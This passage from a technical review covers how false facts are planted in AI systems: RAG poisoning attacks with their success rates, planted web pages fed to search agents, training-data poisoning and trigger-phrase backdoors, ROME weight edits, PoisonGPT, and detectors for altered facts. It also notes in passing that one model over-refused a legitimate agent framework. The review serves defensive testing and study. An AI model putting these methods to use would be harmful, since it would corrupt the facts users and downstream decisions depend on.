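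|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 97% | 44% | 45% |
| Complete answer only | 93% | 64% | 69% |
| Authority only | 65% | 48% | 74% |
| AuthChain (both) | 94% | 81% | 86% |

The authority text succeeded less often overall than the complete answer because the retriever missed it on 35% of questions. When the retriever fetched it, the authority text was slightly more persuasive.

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, March 2026) extended the false correction into an invented history. The text starts from the true fact and describes dated events that lead to the false claim. The attack targets graph-based RAG, which extracts people, things and their relationships from the documents and links them in a network. An isolated false claim has few links to the rest of the network, so the system seldom selects it. PoisonedRAG succeeded 79.8% of the time on ordinary RAG, but only 40.1% when Microsoft's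 GraphRAG searched for individual items in the network and 10.7% when it searched summaries of whole clusters. KEPo did as well as PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG and reached 72.2% on the item search and 31.7% on the cluster search. A company that uses graph-based RAG therefore can't rely on a test that includes only PoisonedRAG.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) uses a similar story on ordinary RAG. It invents events that supposedly made the old answer obsolete and names several authorities that accept the new one. The language model that writes the passage then answers the question from it, and revises the passage if its answer isn't the false one.

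All five attacks assume that the attacker knows the question and can add text to the collection, but none requires access to the model's weights or permission to change existing documents.

| Attack | What else the attacker uses | Passages per question | Question sets | Models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Nothing in the basic version | 5 | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88–99% |
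| CorruptRAG | The right answer | 1 | Same three | Four, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 84–98% |
| AuthChain | Nothing | 1 | Same three | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 74–90% |
| KEPo | The system's normal answer | 1 | Two GraphRAG-Bench sets, MuSiQue | Several, including Claude 4 and Llama 3.1 | 10–83% on graph-based RAG |
| ToxicRAG | A model's guess at the right answer | 1 | Same three as PoisonedRAG | Four small Llama and Qwen models | 61–91% |

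The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because the same attack can score very differently when different researchers test it. On Natural Questions, the fixed-pattern version of CorruptRAG succeeded 89% to 97% of the time in tests by Zhang and colleagues, but 47% to 58% of the time in tests by Lu and colleagues, who used smaller models and a different retriever.

Results can also vary within one study. ToxicRAG fooled Llama 3 8B on 88% of the Natural Questions items in Lu and colleagues' main test, but on 71% in their comparison of retrievers, apparently with the same settings. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the next-best attack in any of their comparisons (0 to 11 points). Each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions. To find out which attack is stronger, a tester needs to use the same questions for both and repeat the runs.

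### How far the results carry over to live services

An attacker can guess that people will ask for an airline's phone number, but can't predict every wording. Rewording alone offers little protection. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, AuthChain's success rates changed by no more than six percentage points in either direction. Success fell further when the questions came after three rounds of related discussion. Against GPT-3.5, it dropped from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier discussion may have supplied evidence for the right answer.

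PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and AuthChain target a set of known questions, so their success rates don't measure how much of a whole subject one planted passage can corrupt. They are among 33 such studies in the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues collected. The other 31 have a wider target, although some of them try to extract private documents rather than plant falsehoods.

The objection about collection size doesn't apply to PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues tested on collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time with 21 million passages from Wikipedia.

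In the ToxicRAG test on Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, so almost half the collection was false. They report that the retriever fetched a planted passage for every question, but this includes passages planted for other questions. The MS MARCO test is more informative because it had 9,139 genuine passages. There the retriever fetched a planted passage for at most 66% of questions, and Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to 62% of all questions. The model therefore gave the false answer in at least 94% of the cases where it received the passage planted for that question (0.62 / 0.66), and most of the attack's failures occurred because the retriever didn't fetch that passage.

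**Ranking and spam filters.** The retrievers in these experiments mainly match passages to the question by meaning or wording. A public search engine can also consider a site's reputation and remove spam, so the attack's success rate must be multiplied by the chance that a planted page gets past these filters. If they stop 95% of planted pages, an attack that succeeds 97% of the time in the laboratory would work for about 5% of pages (0.05 × 0.97). An attacker can respond by publishing thousands of pages or using hacked sites with good reputations, as the fake phone number campaigns do.

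The laboratory results apply better to a company's internal collection, which may have no reputation scores or spam filter. The main obstacle there is getting permission to add a document, and many employees and suppliers already have that permission.

An agent can choose its own search terms and search again if the results look doubtful. When Zou and colleagues tried PoisonedRAG on a simple agent, the attack succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three question sets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% on their basic system.

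### Agents that search the web

Two 2026 studies tested more capable agents. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They saved real Google results and replaced one or three of the top entries with pages promoting a product or service of the attacker's choice. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended that product or service.

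| Model | One official-looking page | Three seemingly independent pages | Three pages, later ones citing earlier ones | All six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Average of 13 models | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

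The last column includes three methods that rarely worked, such as hiding text in a page's code. A real attacker would choose the best method, so 73% is a better guide to Gemini 3 Flash's weakness than 31%. Adding different false sources raised the success rate, but repeating the same source didn't.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 264 attacks, although this result is still compatible with an attack success rate of about 1%. It was also too cautious in a separate test about installing add-ons for agents, where it rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate agent framework, in eight of ten cases without any attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly every attack in the main test, so a good score on one task is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

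Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, came closer to testing altered facts. They generated four invented webs with 15,476 articles in total and asked 587 questions that GPT-5 couldn't reliably answer from stored knowledge. In the attack runs, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results, and the agent could then search and read without limit.

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
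|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 made about the same number of searches and page reads in both conditions (6.5 and 6.6 on average), so it rarely responded to the conflict by looking further. People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and came from only one of the four webs, but it shows that the task was possible.

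The drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often the system gave the planted answer, because it may have given a different wrong answer. Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents trust the top result too much, but they didn't test other positions. Chen, Ren and colleagues found that position made little difference in their experiment.

The two studies are compatible because an agent can reject an unfamiliar brand but still accept an invented statistic about an event it has no information about. An altered amount for a small bank's fine is more like the invented statistic, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score on recommendations is little evidence that it would catch altered figures.

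Both studies also guarantee that the attacker's page appears in the search results. They measure what an agent does with a false page but don't estimate how often a live search engine would show it.

### A safe way to run the test

Publishing false pages to find out whether a live service retrieves them would put real people at risk, and copies can survive after the tester deletes the originals. Testers can answer most of the same questions with a private copy of the system.

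1. **Copy the collection and the system.** The copy should use the same retriever, prompt, model and number of passages as the real one. For a web agent, the tester can save real search results and insert the false page locally, as Chen, Ren and colleagues did, or build a small invented web. If the model runs on another company's servers, the tester should check that the company won't keep the test passages or train on them.
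2. **Run every question without a planted passage.** This gives the ordinary error rate and shows which true passages the retriever normally finds.
3. **Mark each planted passage.** An identifier belongs in a database field that neither the retriever nor the model reads, because a visible label would change the result. A separate list should record the identifier, the question, the original fact and the altered fact. Any copy that leaves the test system does need a visible label. Lu and colleagues plan to label their published examples as synthetic and, where possible, keep search engines from indexing them.
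4. **Plant one passage at a time.** Planted passages can turn up for the wrong question. In Zou and colleagues' test, a question about the number of seasons of a *Star Wars* series fetched a false passage about the number of Death Stars. The tester should ask the target question in several wordings, along with a few related questions, and log every passage the system fetches.
5. **Remove the passage before the next run.** Shah and Ozgur did this after every run so that one false article couldn't affect the next result. Deleting the text may not be enough, because the search index, saved answers and an agent's memory can each hold a copy. Restoring the whole system from a clean backup is safer.
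6. **Check that nothing remains.** After the last run, the tester searches for every identifier and altered fact on the list, then repeats the questions from step 2. If an altered fact appears more often than it did in the first runs, a copy has probably survived, and nobody should reuse the system until the tester has found it.

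## Testing for false facts in training data and model weights

A developer can delete a planted passage from a document collection. A false fact in a model's weights is harder to remove, and it can affect answers even when the system retrieves nothing. It can get there by three routes:

- **False statements in training text.** The attacker publishes or inserts text that states the altered fact, and the model learns it as it learns anything else. The false answer can then appear for anyone who asks about the subject.
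- **A trigger phrase.** The attacker's training text pairs an unusual phrase with some unwanted behaviour. The model behaves normally until a prompt contains that phrase, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably see nothing wrong.
- **Knowledge editing.** The attacker rewrites one chosen fact directly in a finished model's weights.

### A game that turns facts into decisions

Most studies of false training text only ask the model about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu also measured what happens when somebody acts on the model's answers. They trained eight open models on text to which they had added, for each target country, 1,000 statements naming a false capital, such as Berlin for France. They compared each model with a matched copy trained on the true capitals.

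They first probed each model directly, with five unfinished sentences per country. For the true capital o and the false capital õ, they calculated

r = exp L(õ) / (exp L(o) + exp L(õ))

where L is the average log probability per token. The model prefers the false capital if r is above 0.5.

The same models then took part in a game called *Guess the Capital*. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program with no geographic data has to pick the capital using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" Each city has its own pattern of seven answers, and any two patterns differ in four places. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so one wrong answer can't change the choice. The training text contained nothing about the game.

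| Model | False capital preferred in direct probes | False choices in the game, true training | False choices, false training | Correct choices, true training | Correct choices, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
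| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct probes, but they made false choices in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthful training.

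Part of this gap comes from the game's rules. Only four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the program normally picks the false one only if at least three of those four answers favour it. In separate runs with the smallest model, 42.4% of answers to a single such question favoured the false capital, compared with about 28% after truthful training. If the four answers were independent, at least three would favour the false capital on about 21% of boards after false training and 7% after truthful training. This rough estimate ignores ties and mistakes on the other three questions, but it is close to the 21.3% and 6.9% in the table. Asking about a group of cities instead of giving the model a sentence to complete therefore seems to have cut the effect from 100% to 42%, and the program's error correction roughly halved it again. A real decision that depends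 on a single answer wouldn't have that error correction.

The experiment measures what a false fact does after a model has learned it, but it is a poor guide to how easily an attacker could plant one. In the Qwen2.5 runs, false statements made up about 35% of the training text, far more than anyone could realistically insert into a large web collection.

### When the direct answer is right and the decision is wrong

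Even when a model answers a direct question correctly, false training data may still affect its decisions. After training on 500 false statements per target, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5B model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 on which the 1.5B model did. Two copies trained on true statements differed in this way on an average of only 3 boards for the 0.5B model and 1.5 for the 1.5B model.

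This can happen because false training can nearly close the gap between the true and false capitals' probabilities without reversing it. For the facts that passed the probe, the false capital's average log probability per token was 18.4 below the true capital's before the false training and only 0.15 below afterward. A tester who records only pass or fail would miss this change, so testers should report the margin too. They should also read the model's written answers. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found some answers that gave the false capital although the true one had scored higher, and none that did the reverse.

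False training also caused errors with no obvious link to the planted answer. Gemma 2 9B's correct choices fell by 26.4 points, while its false choices rose by only 10.3, so a test that counts only the altered fact would miss more than half of the drop. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the closest overall match may be a third city.

Later training on the truth repaired the direct answers much better than the decisions. In one experiment with a Qwen model, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements with false ones, then trained the model on the correct capitals. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but chose correctly on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model first trained on the true statements and then given the same correction chose correctly on 88.4% of boards.

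However, the corrected model picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the correction had not merely hidden the false capitals. The model did badly even on questions where the true and false capitals were in the same group, so it seems to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question. Game accuracy fell much less when the false statements had been added beside the true ones, from 88.8% before the correction to 82.7% after it. Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy after the correction whether or not they had been trained on false statements, so only the Qwen replacement experiment links the loss to that training.

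### The bushfire story that outlasted its number

On 6 January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, police in New South Wales reported that 183 people faced legal action, a total that included cautions. Police had charged only 24 people over alleged deliberately lit fires, but Facebook posts misapplied the total, claiming that 183 arsonists had been arrested.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. (The paper's main text identifies the model as Qwen3.5, but its appendix says Qwen2.5-1.5B.) The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training text. They trained three models on each version and gave every model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the requests contained the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson.

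The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. It was most common in briefings, appearing in seven of nine. The eight answers that didn't repeat the planted figure of 183 gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests instead. The three models trained on false posts differed widely, with the claim in 2, 5 and 8 of their 12 answers, so a single training run could easily have made the problem look minor or severe.

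The researchers then wrote passages that changed the number and the legal wording separately:

| Training passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the number and the accusation separately. An attacker could keep the true figure of 24, change "charged" to "arrested for arson", and get past any check that covers only numbers.

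In another test, the researchers asked for the number of people charged and compared each reply with limits of 50 and 100. The true figure is below both. Late in training, 183 appeared in only 3 of 48 replies from the models trained on the false posts, down from 22, but wrong results had risen from 78 to 86 of 96 comparisons. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is also above both limits. The neutral models' replies also moved towards 133, and 68 of their results were wrong, so the false posts account for only part of the 86. Corrected training gave 48 wrong results.

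When the prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of 12 answers repeated the false claim of arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong count. Tests for learned falsehoods should therefore include questions without a document, because a good document can hide the problem.

### Medical misinformation in training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller share of false text in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text, and found that replacing 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to write harmful medical text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 false articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

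Alber and colleagues trained their larger models, which have 4 billion weights, on 104.7 billion tokens, according to their supplement, so 0.001% of the training data is about a million tokens. They gave the models openings such as a medical term followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. This test measures harmful writing about a subject, and the false articles argued at length against accepted medical guidance. The result is good evidence that a little misinformation can affect a whole topic, but weaker evidence that changing 5 mg to 15 mg in a few articles would change the dose a model reports.

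The supplement also sorts the parts of The Pile by how easily outsiders could add false text. It rates general web pages, GitHub and StackExchange as vulnerable, and PubMed's research papers as stable. Most of the medical terms came from PubMed, but a significant share came from general web pages. A developer can sort its own training sources the same way and first test facts that appear mainly in the vulnerable ones.

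Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the attack, because the corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports nearly unchanged scores for GPT-4o after further training on poisoned medical examples. MedQA, one of the benchmarks, has 1,273 test questions and can't detect a false fact that none of them covers.

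Alber and colleagues had more success checking a model's output against a database of medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. If both figures describe the same test, about one in five flags was a false alarm.

### Trigger phrases and the 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size they tested, while 100 were too few. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

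Those 72 models were trained to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. In an example that Anthropic published, a document opens with an ordinary sentence about phosphate uptake in plant cells, followed by the trigger phrase and a run of random words. A model trained on enough of these documents writes nonsense whenever a prompt contains the trigger. Smaller experiments taught a model to switch from English to German, or to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues didn't test substituted facts, so their figure of 250 documents can't be taken as the number needed to change a date or a dose.

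The number of poisoned documents needed could be quite different for false facts. Clean training text contains nothing about what should follow an invented trigger phrase, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents. An enormous number of true statements contradict a false capital of France, while only three news articles may contradict a false fine for Halden Bank. I expect the number needed to depend heavily on how often the true fact appears, but these experiments can't settle that.

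Attackers can also tie a false fact to a trigger. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a trigger word that makes BioGPT, a biomedical model, give a chosen false answer. Someone testing their own training process can plant a known trigger and ask each question with the trigger, without it, and with a similar phrase. Souly and colleagues used similar phrases to check that the behaviour depended on the exact trigger. Someone testing a model trained elsewhere doesn't know which phrase to try, and correct answers to ordinary questions are only weak evidence that the model has no trigger.

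### Editing one fact in a finished model

Researchers write a knowledge edit as

e = (s, r, o, o\*)

where s is the subject, r the relation, o the old object and o\* the new one. An example from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, is (vaccines, contain, antigens, microchips). For the invented bank, the edit would be (Halden Bank, received a fine of, 2.4 million, 4.2 million).

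ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a common method, treats part of one layer as a lookup table. When a prompt mentions Halden Bank, the earlier layers produce a list of numbers k, called a key, that helps to identify the bank. A weight matrix W turns the key into another list, Wk, which carries information about the bank to later layers. The editor works out which list v\* would lead the model to say 4.2 million, then changes W so that k produces it. In its simplest form, the change is

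W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v\*. If another subject's key q is at right angles to k, then kᵀq is zero and W′q = Wq, so the edit doesn't change that subject's output. Real keys are rarely at exact right angles, so an edit also affects some other answers. ROME reduces this side effect with an extra weighting based on the keys the model usually produces.

Some studies also count "in-context editing" as editing, although it puts the false statement in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. For a tester, this is the same as the altered-passage test. All the GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 results in *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) come from in-context methods, so they aren't evidence about tampered weights.

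### How far an edit spreads

Chen and colleagues asked the models about each edited fact in three ways. For the vaccine example, the direct question was "What do vaccines contain?", the paraphrase was "What is claimed to be contained in vaccines?", and the alias question replaced "vaccines" with "immunizations". The table shows how often models gave the planted answer after a ROME edit. The specialist facts use rare technical terms.

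| Model | Common facts: direct | Paraphrase | Alias | Specialist facts: direct | Paraphrase | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 70% | 72% | 52% | 47% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85% | 40% | 55% | 83% | 43% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73% | 54% | 53% | 58% | 49% | 13% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 47% | 49% | 80% | 61% | 13% |
| Alpaca 7B | 45% | 32% | 23% | 53% | 38% | 6% |

When a question used another name for a specialist subject, the model often did not give the planted answer, probably because it only weakly associated the two names.

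An unedited model could truthfully give the planted answer to the vaccine paraphrase, because people do claim that vaccines contain microchips. Before any edit, Llama 3 gave planted answers to 10% of the paraphrases but 1% of the direct questions. A paraphrase should ask for the same fact as the original question, and the tester should also put it to the unedited model.

The effect is weaker still on questions that need several steps. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the tester asks which river flows through the city where the tower stands. The model has to use the altered location and then recall the Tiber. Mao and colleagues tested such questions on three models edited with the ROME method. The models reproduced 86% to 100% of the edited facts when asked directly, but gave the final answer that followed from the edits in only 18% to 24% of cases. They had already given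 that answer in 16% to 22% of cases before the edits.

Edits that resembled real changes over time seemed to spread better. Llama 3 8B reached the expected final answer in 45.6% of those cases, compared with 21.0% for facts that were simply false. Mao and colleagues conclude that models take up plausible updates more easily. But 76% of the time-based questions needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the others, which may explain much of the difference.

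Mao and colleagues also describe malicious edits as hard to notice, because Llama 3 8B's scores on four general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points after ROME edits that planted misinformation. But on questions chosen to be unrelated to the edit, the three models kept their original answer only 41% to 50% of the time. A tester who compares a suspect model with the official version on a few hundred specific facts may therefore find changes that a general benchmark misses.

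An edited model can also go back to the true answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3 to name a new US president. It gave the new name when asked normally, but returned to Joe Biden when the prompt began with a question about whether Biden was the president. Putting a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question restored that answer in 55% of cases after ROME edits and in over 70% with two newer methods. Xie and colleagues selected cases that showed this behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary facts. Testers should still leave the original fact out of the question, because a model that otherwise answers 4.2 million could correctly answer yes to "Was Halden Bank's fine 2.4 million?"

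*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* tested 1,025 false biomedical facts, each planted by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The falsehoods spread into the model's free-text answers, but its performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the security company Mithril Security, demonstrated in *PoisonGPT* how an edited model could reach the public. They used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the Moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. Anyone who mistyped the name could have downloaded the altered model and built, for example, a history tutor with it. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers disclosed what they had done.

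They argue that benchmarks would hardly detect the edit, because the two models' accuracy on ToxiGen differed by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen tests how a model handles toxic language, so it wouldn't be expected to detect a changed fact about the Moon. A direct question about that fact would have revealed the change, but a tester would have had to think of asking it. Huynh later called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact", in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The demonstration proves that the attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how many people would download such a model.

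### Poisoned summarisers and flipped bits

An attacker can also poison the examples that teach a model to summarise. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2024) tested this on three older summarisers, BART, T5 and PEGASUS, each trained on 2,000 examples. The researchers estimated which examples influenced the model most and rewrote those summaries to reverse their sentiment or add toxic language. Poisoning 5% of the examples had a slight effect, and poisoning 30% strongly changed all three models. BART also began copying sentences from the source instead of writing its own when 7.5% of the examples were poisoned, and T5 and PEGASUS began doing so at 10%.

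A tester could adapt the method to changed facts, which weren't its original target. The tester would alter one amount in some of the training summaries and leave the articles unchanged. The trained model would then summarise new, unaltered articles. If it reports more wrong amounts than a model trained on the original summaries, it has learned to misreport numbers, and checking the source articles for tampering would not reveal the problem.

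Bit-flip attacks change a model's weights by causing faults in the computer's memory. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) flipped 50 bits in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 65.7% to 7.6%, but its answers still read almost as naturally as before. The method lowers a model's general accuracy rather than planting a chosen fact. It also requires full knowledge of the model and the ability to disturb specific memory cells, so most substitution tests can leave it out.

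### Running the test

The test needs two copies of a model that differ only in the fact under test. One learns that the regulator fined Halden Bank 2.4 million euros, and the other learns 4.2 million. For an edited model, the comparison copy can have an edit of the same kind that writes in the true value. Both copies then answer four kinds of question, with no document supplied and web search off:

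1. **Direct questions.** "How much did the regulator fine Halden Bank?" The tester records the written answer and, where the model provides them, the probabilities of both values.
2. **Paraphrases and other names.** "What penalty did HB receive?" These questions check whether the falsehood depends on the wording used in training.
3. **Summaries and briefings.** "Write a short briefing on Halden Bank's dealings with its regulator." The tester scores the amount and the accusation separately, because either can appear without the other.
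4. **Decisions.** Suppose a company won't work with any bank that has received a fine above 3 million euros. The tester asks whether it can work with Halden Bank. The true figure allows it and the altered figure doesn't.

The decision needs its own control, such as a limit of 10 million, for which both copies should give the same answer. A difference would suggest that the false training did wider damage. Tian and Rizoiu included such limits in the bushfire test. Wrong decisions that don't match the altered fact should have a separate column in the results, since they made up most of Gemma's losses in the capital game.

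A tester can find out how much false text it takes to change a model's answers by repeating the training with more and more false statements. *Layer of Truth* (2025) uses this design with pairs of true and false statements about well-established facts, and checks whether the change carries over to other prompts, tasks and languages. The results for the smallest amounts matter most, because an attacker is unlikely to control a large share of a model's training data.

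Extra questions can't make up for too few training runs. In the bushfire test, 36 answers came from only three models trained on false posts, and those models differed widely. If the budget allows 60 answers, five training runs with 12 questions each will give a much better idea of the risk than one run with 60.

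## Detecting changed facts

In the tests so far, the tester knew which fact had changed. A detector in a live system doesn't, so it has to compare the text with something else, and the attacks it can catch depend on what it compares the text with.

| Comparison | Changes it can catch | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output with source | Errors by the summariser, edits to an answer on its way to the user | Any change to the source |
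| Claim with outside evidence | An altered source, if the true value exists elsewhere | Facts with only one source, altered evidence |
| Answer with its causes | Several planted passages that agree, some edits to a model's weights | One altered document |
| Text with its original version | Any later edit | A text that was false from the start |

### Comparing the output with its source

The simplest checkers extract the names and numbers from a summary and look for each one in the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, describe a checker that accepts a number if it passes any of four tests:

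- it equals a number in the source once both are in the same format, such as 2,500 and 2.5K
- it is within 5% of a number in the source
- it follows by arithmetic from numbers in the source, such as a half-year total from two quarters
- it is the same date in another form, such as "last Tuesday"

The 5% rule prevents false alarms about rounding, but it also lets small changes through. If the source gives Halden Bank's fine as 2.4 million, anything from 2.28 to 2.52 million passes. Years need an exemption because 5% of 1998 is almost 100 years, but the description doesn't mention one. The checker labels each number with the phrase it belongs to, but it uses the label only to choose between several matches. A summary that gives the bank's 20 million profit as its fine would therefore pass the number check.

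Katwe and colleagues turn the matches into a score for quantities:

QHI = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ + eᶠ)

Here a measures how far the numbers in the source, a reference summary and the new summary overlap, b does the same for the two summaries, and c for the source and the new summary. d is the share of the new summary's numbers that appear in neither of the other texts, and f is meant to measure omissions. If all three texts contain the same ten numbers, the formula gives 0.503. Replacing one of the ten in the new summary with a false number lowers the score only to 0.489, so a tester looking for substitutions is better off reading the list of unmatched numbers than the score. The combined index for names, relations and quantities has a correlation of 0.66 with human judgements, but that figure is based on averages for 16 summarisers and gives little indication of whether the index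 would catch one wrong digit.

Number formats also cause detection errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that an automatic number detector had a 13% false alarm rate in a small hand check. Six of the seven false alarms were correct figures that the model had written as currency, such as "$X million".

Question-based checkers are better at checking what a number refers to. A program writes a question about each fact in the summary, such as "How much was the fine?", answers it once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers. If the summary gave the 20 million profit as the fine, the two answers would differ. However, the model answering the questions can also misread the source.

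### Trained checkers

A third approach is to train a model on correct and incorrect sentences. Kryściński and colleagues trained FactCC on about a million sentences, many of them with swapped names or numbers, and tested it on 503 sentences from real summaries. It reached 74% accuracy, weighted so that guessing would score 50%. The same kind of model scored only 52% when trained on general fact-checking data, so the training examples have to resemble the errors the model needs to detect.

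*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained two newer checkers on 15,660 examples written by language models. Each checker finds the relevant source sentence, names the type of error and proposes a correction. The table compares the two checkers with general models given instructions but no examples.

| Model | Entity errors labelled correctly | Error-free summaries passed |
|---|---|---|
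| InFi-Checker (Qwen) | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| InFi-Checker (Llama) | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 84.9% |
| o3 | 61.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 41.3% |

The first column credits a model for noticing a wrong name only if it also labels the type of error correctly, so it isn't a detection rate. On six other test sets, where models only had to detect whether a text contained an error, GPT-5 had the highest average score. The entity column also seems to rest on very few cases, because most of its percentages are consistent with a total of 21, of which GPT-5 would have labelled 12 correctly.

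The trained checkers had another advantage because the same procedure produced the errors in their training and test data. On FRANK, a set of real summaries that people had labelled, the Qwen version scored 77.2% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%. For a buyer, that comparison deserves much more weight than the table. InFi-Check has no category for wrong numbers, so none of these scores measures how well it would catch a change to the amount of a fine.

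Errors in numbers appear to be harder to identify than errors in names. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a detector for answers about finance identified the type of error with an F1 score of 0.84 for entities, 0.78 for times and 0.68 for numbers. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) found that the strongest models handle most entity errors well, but every model was about 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate on summaries of dialogue than on answers to questions. *Mycelium* (2026) argues that such scores depend on the test set as well as the detector. A supplier's score of 95% on financial questions is therefore weak evidence of how well its detector would work on hospital letters.

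### A faithful summary of an altered source

Every checker described so far measures faithfulness rather than factuality, a limit that Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge for FactCC.

Suppose an attacker changes a fine in an article from 2.4 million to 4.2 million. A checker that compares summaries with the article will pass a summary that repeats the false figure. If the summariser restores the true figure, a good checker will report an error, and a system that automatically corrects such errors would put the false figure back. Better checkers are more likely to flag the true figure because they miss fewer disagreements with the altered article.

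These checks are still useful against other attacks. If a relay changes the answer on its way back, or someone has trained the summariser to misreport amounts, the article is still correct, so comparing the answer with it can expose the change. The check has to run on the user's side of the relay, with a copy of the article that didn't pass through the relay.

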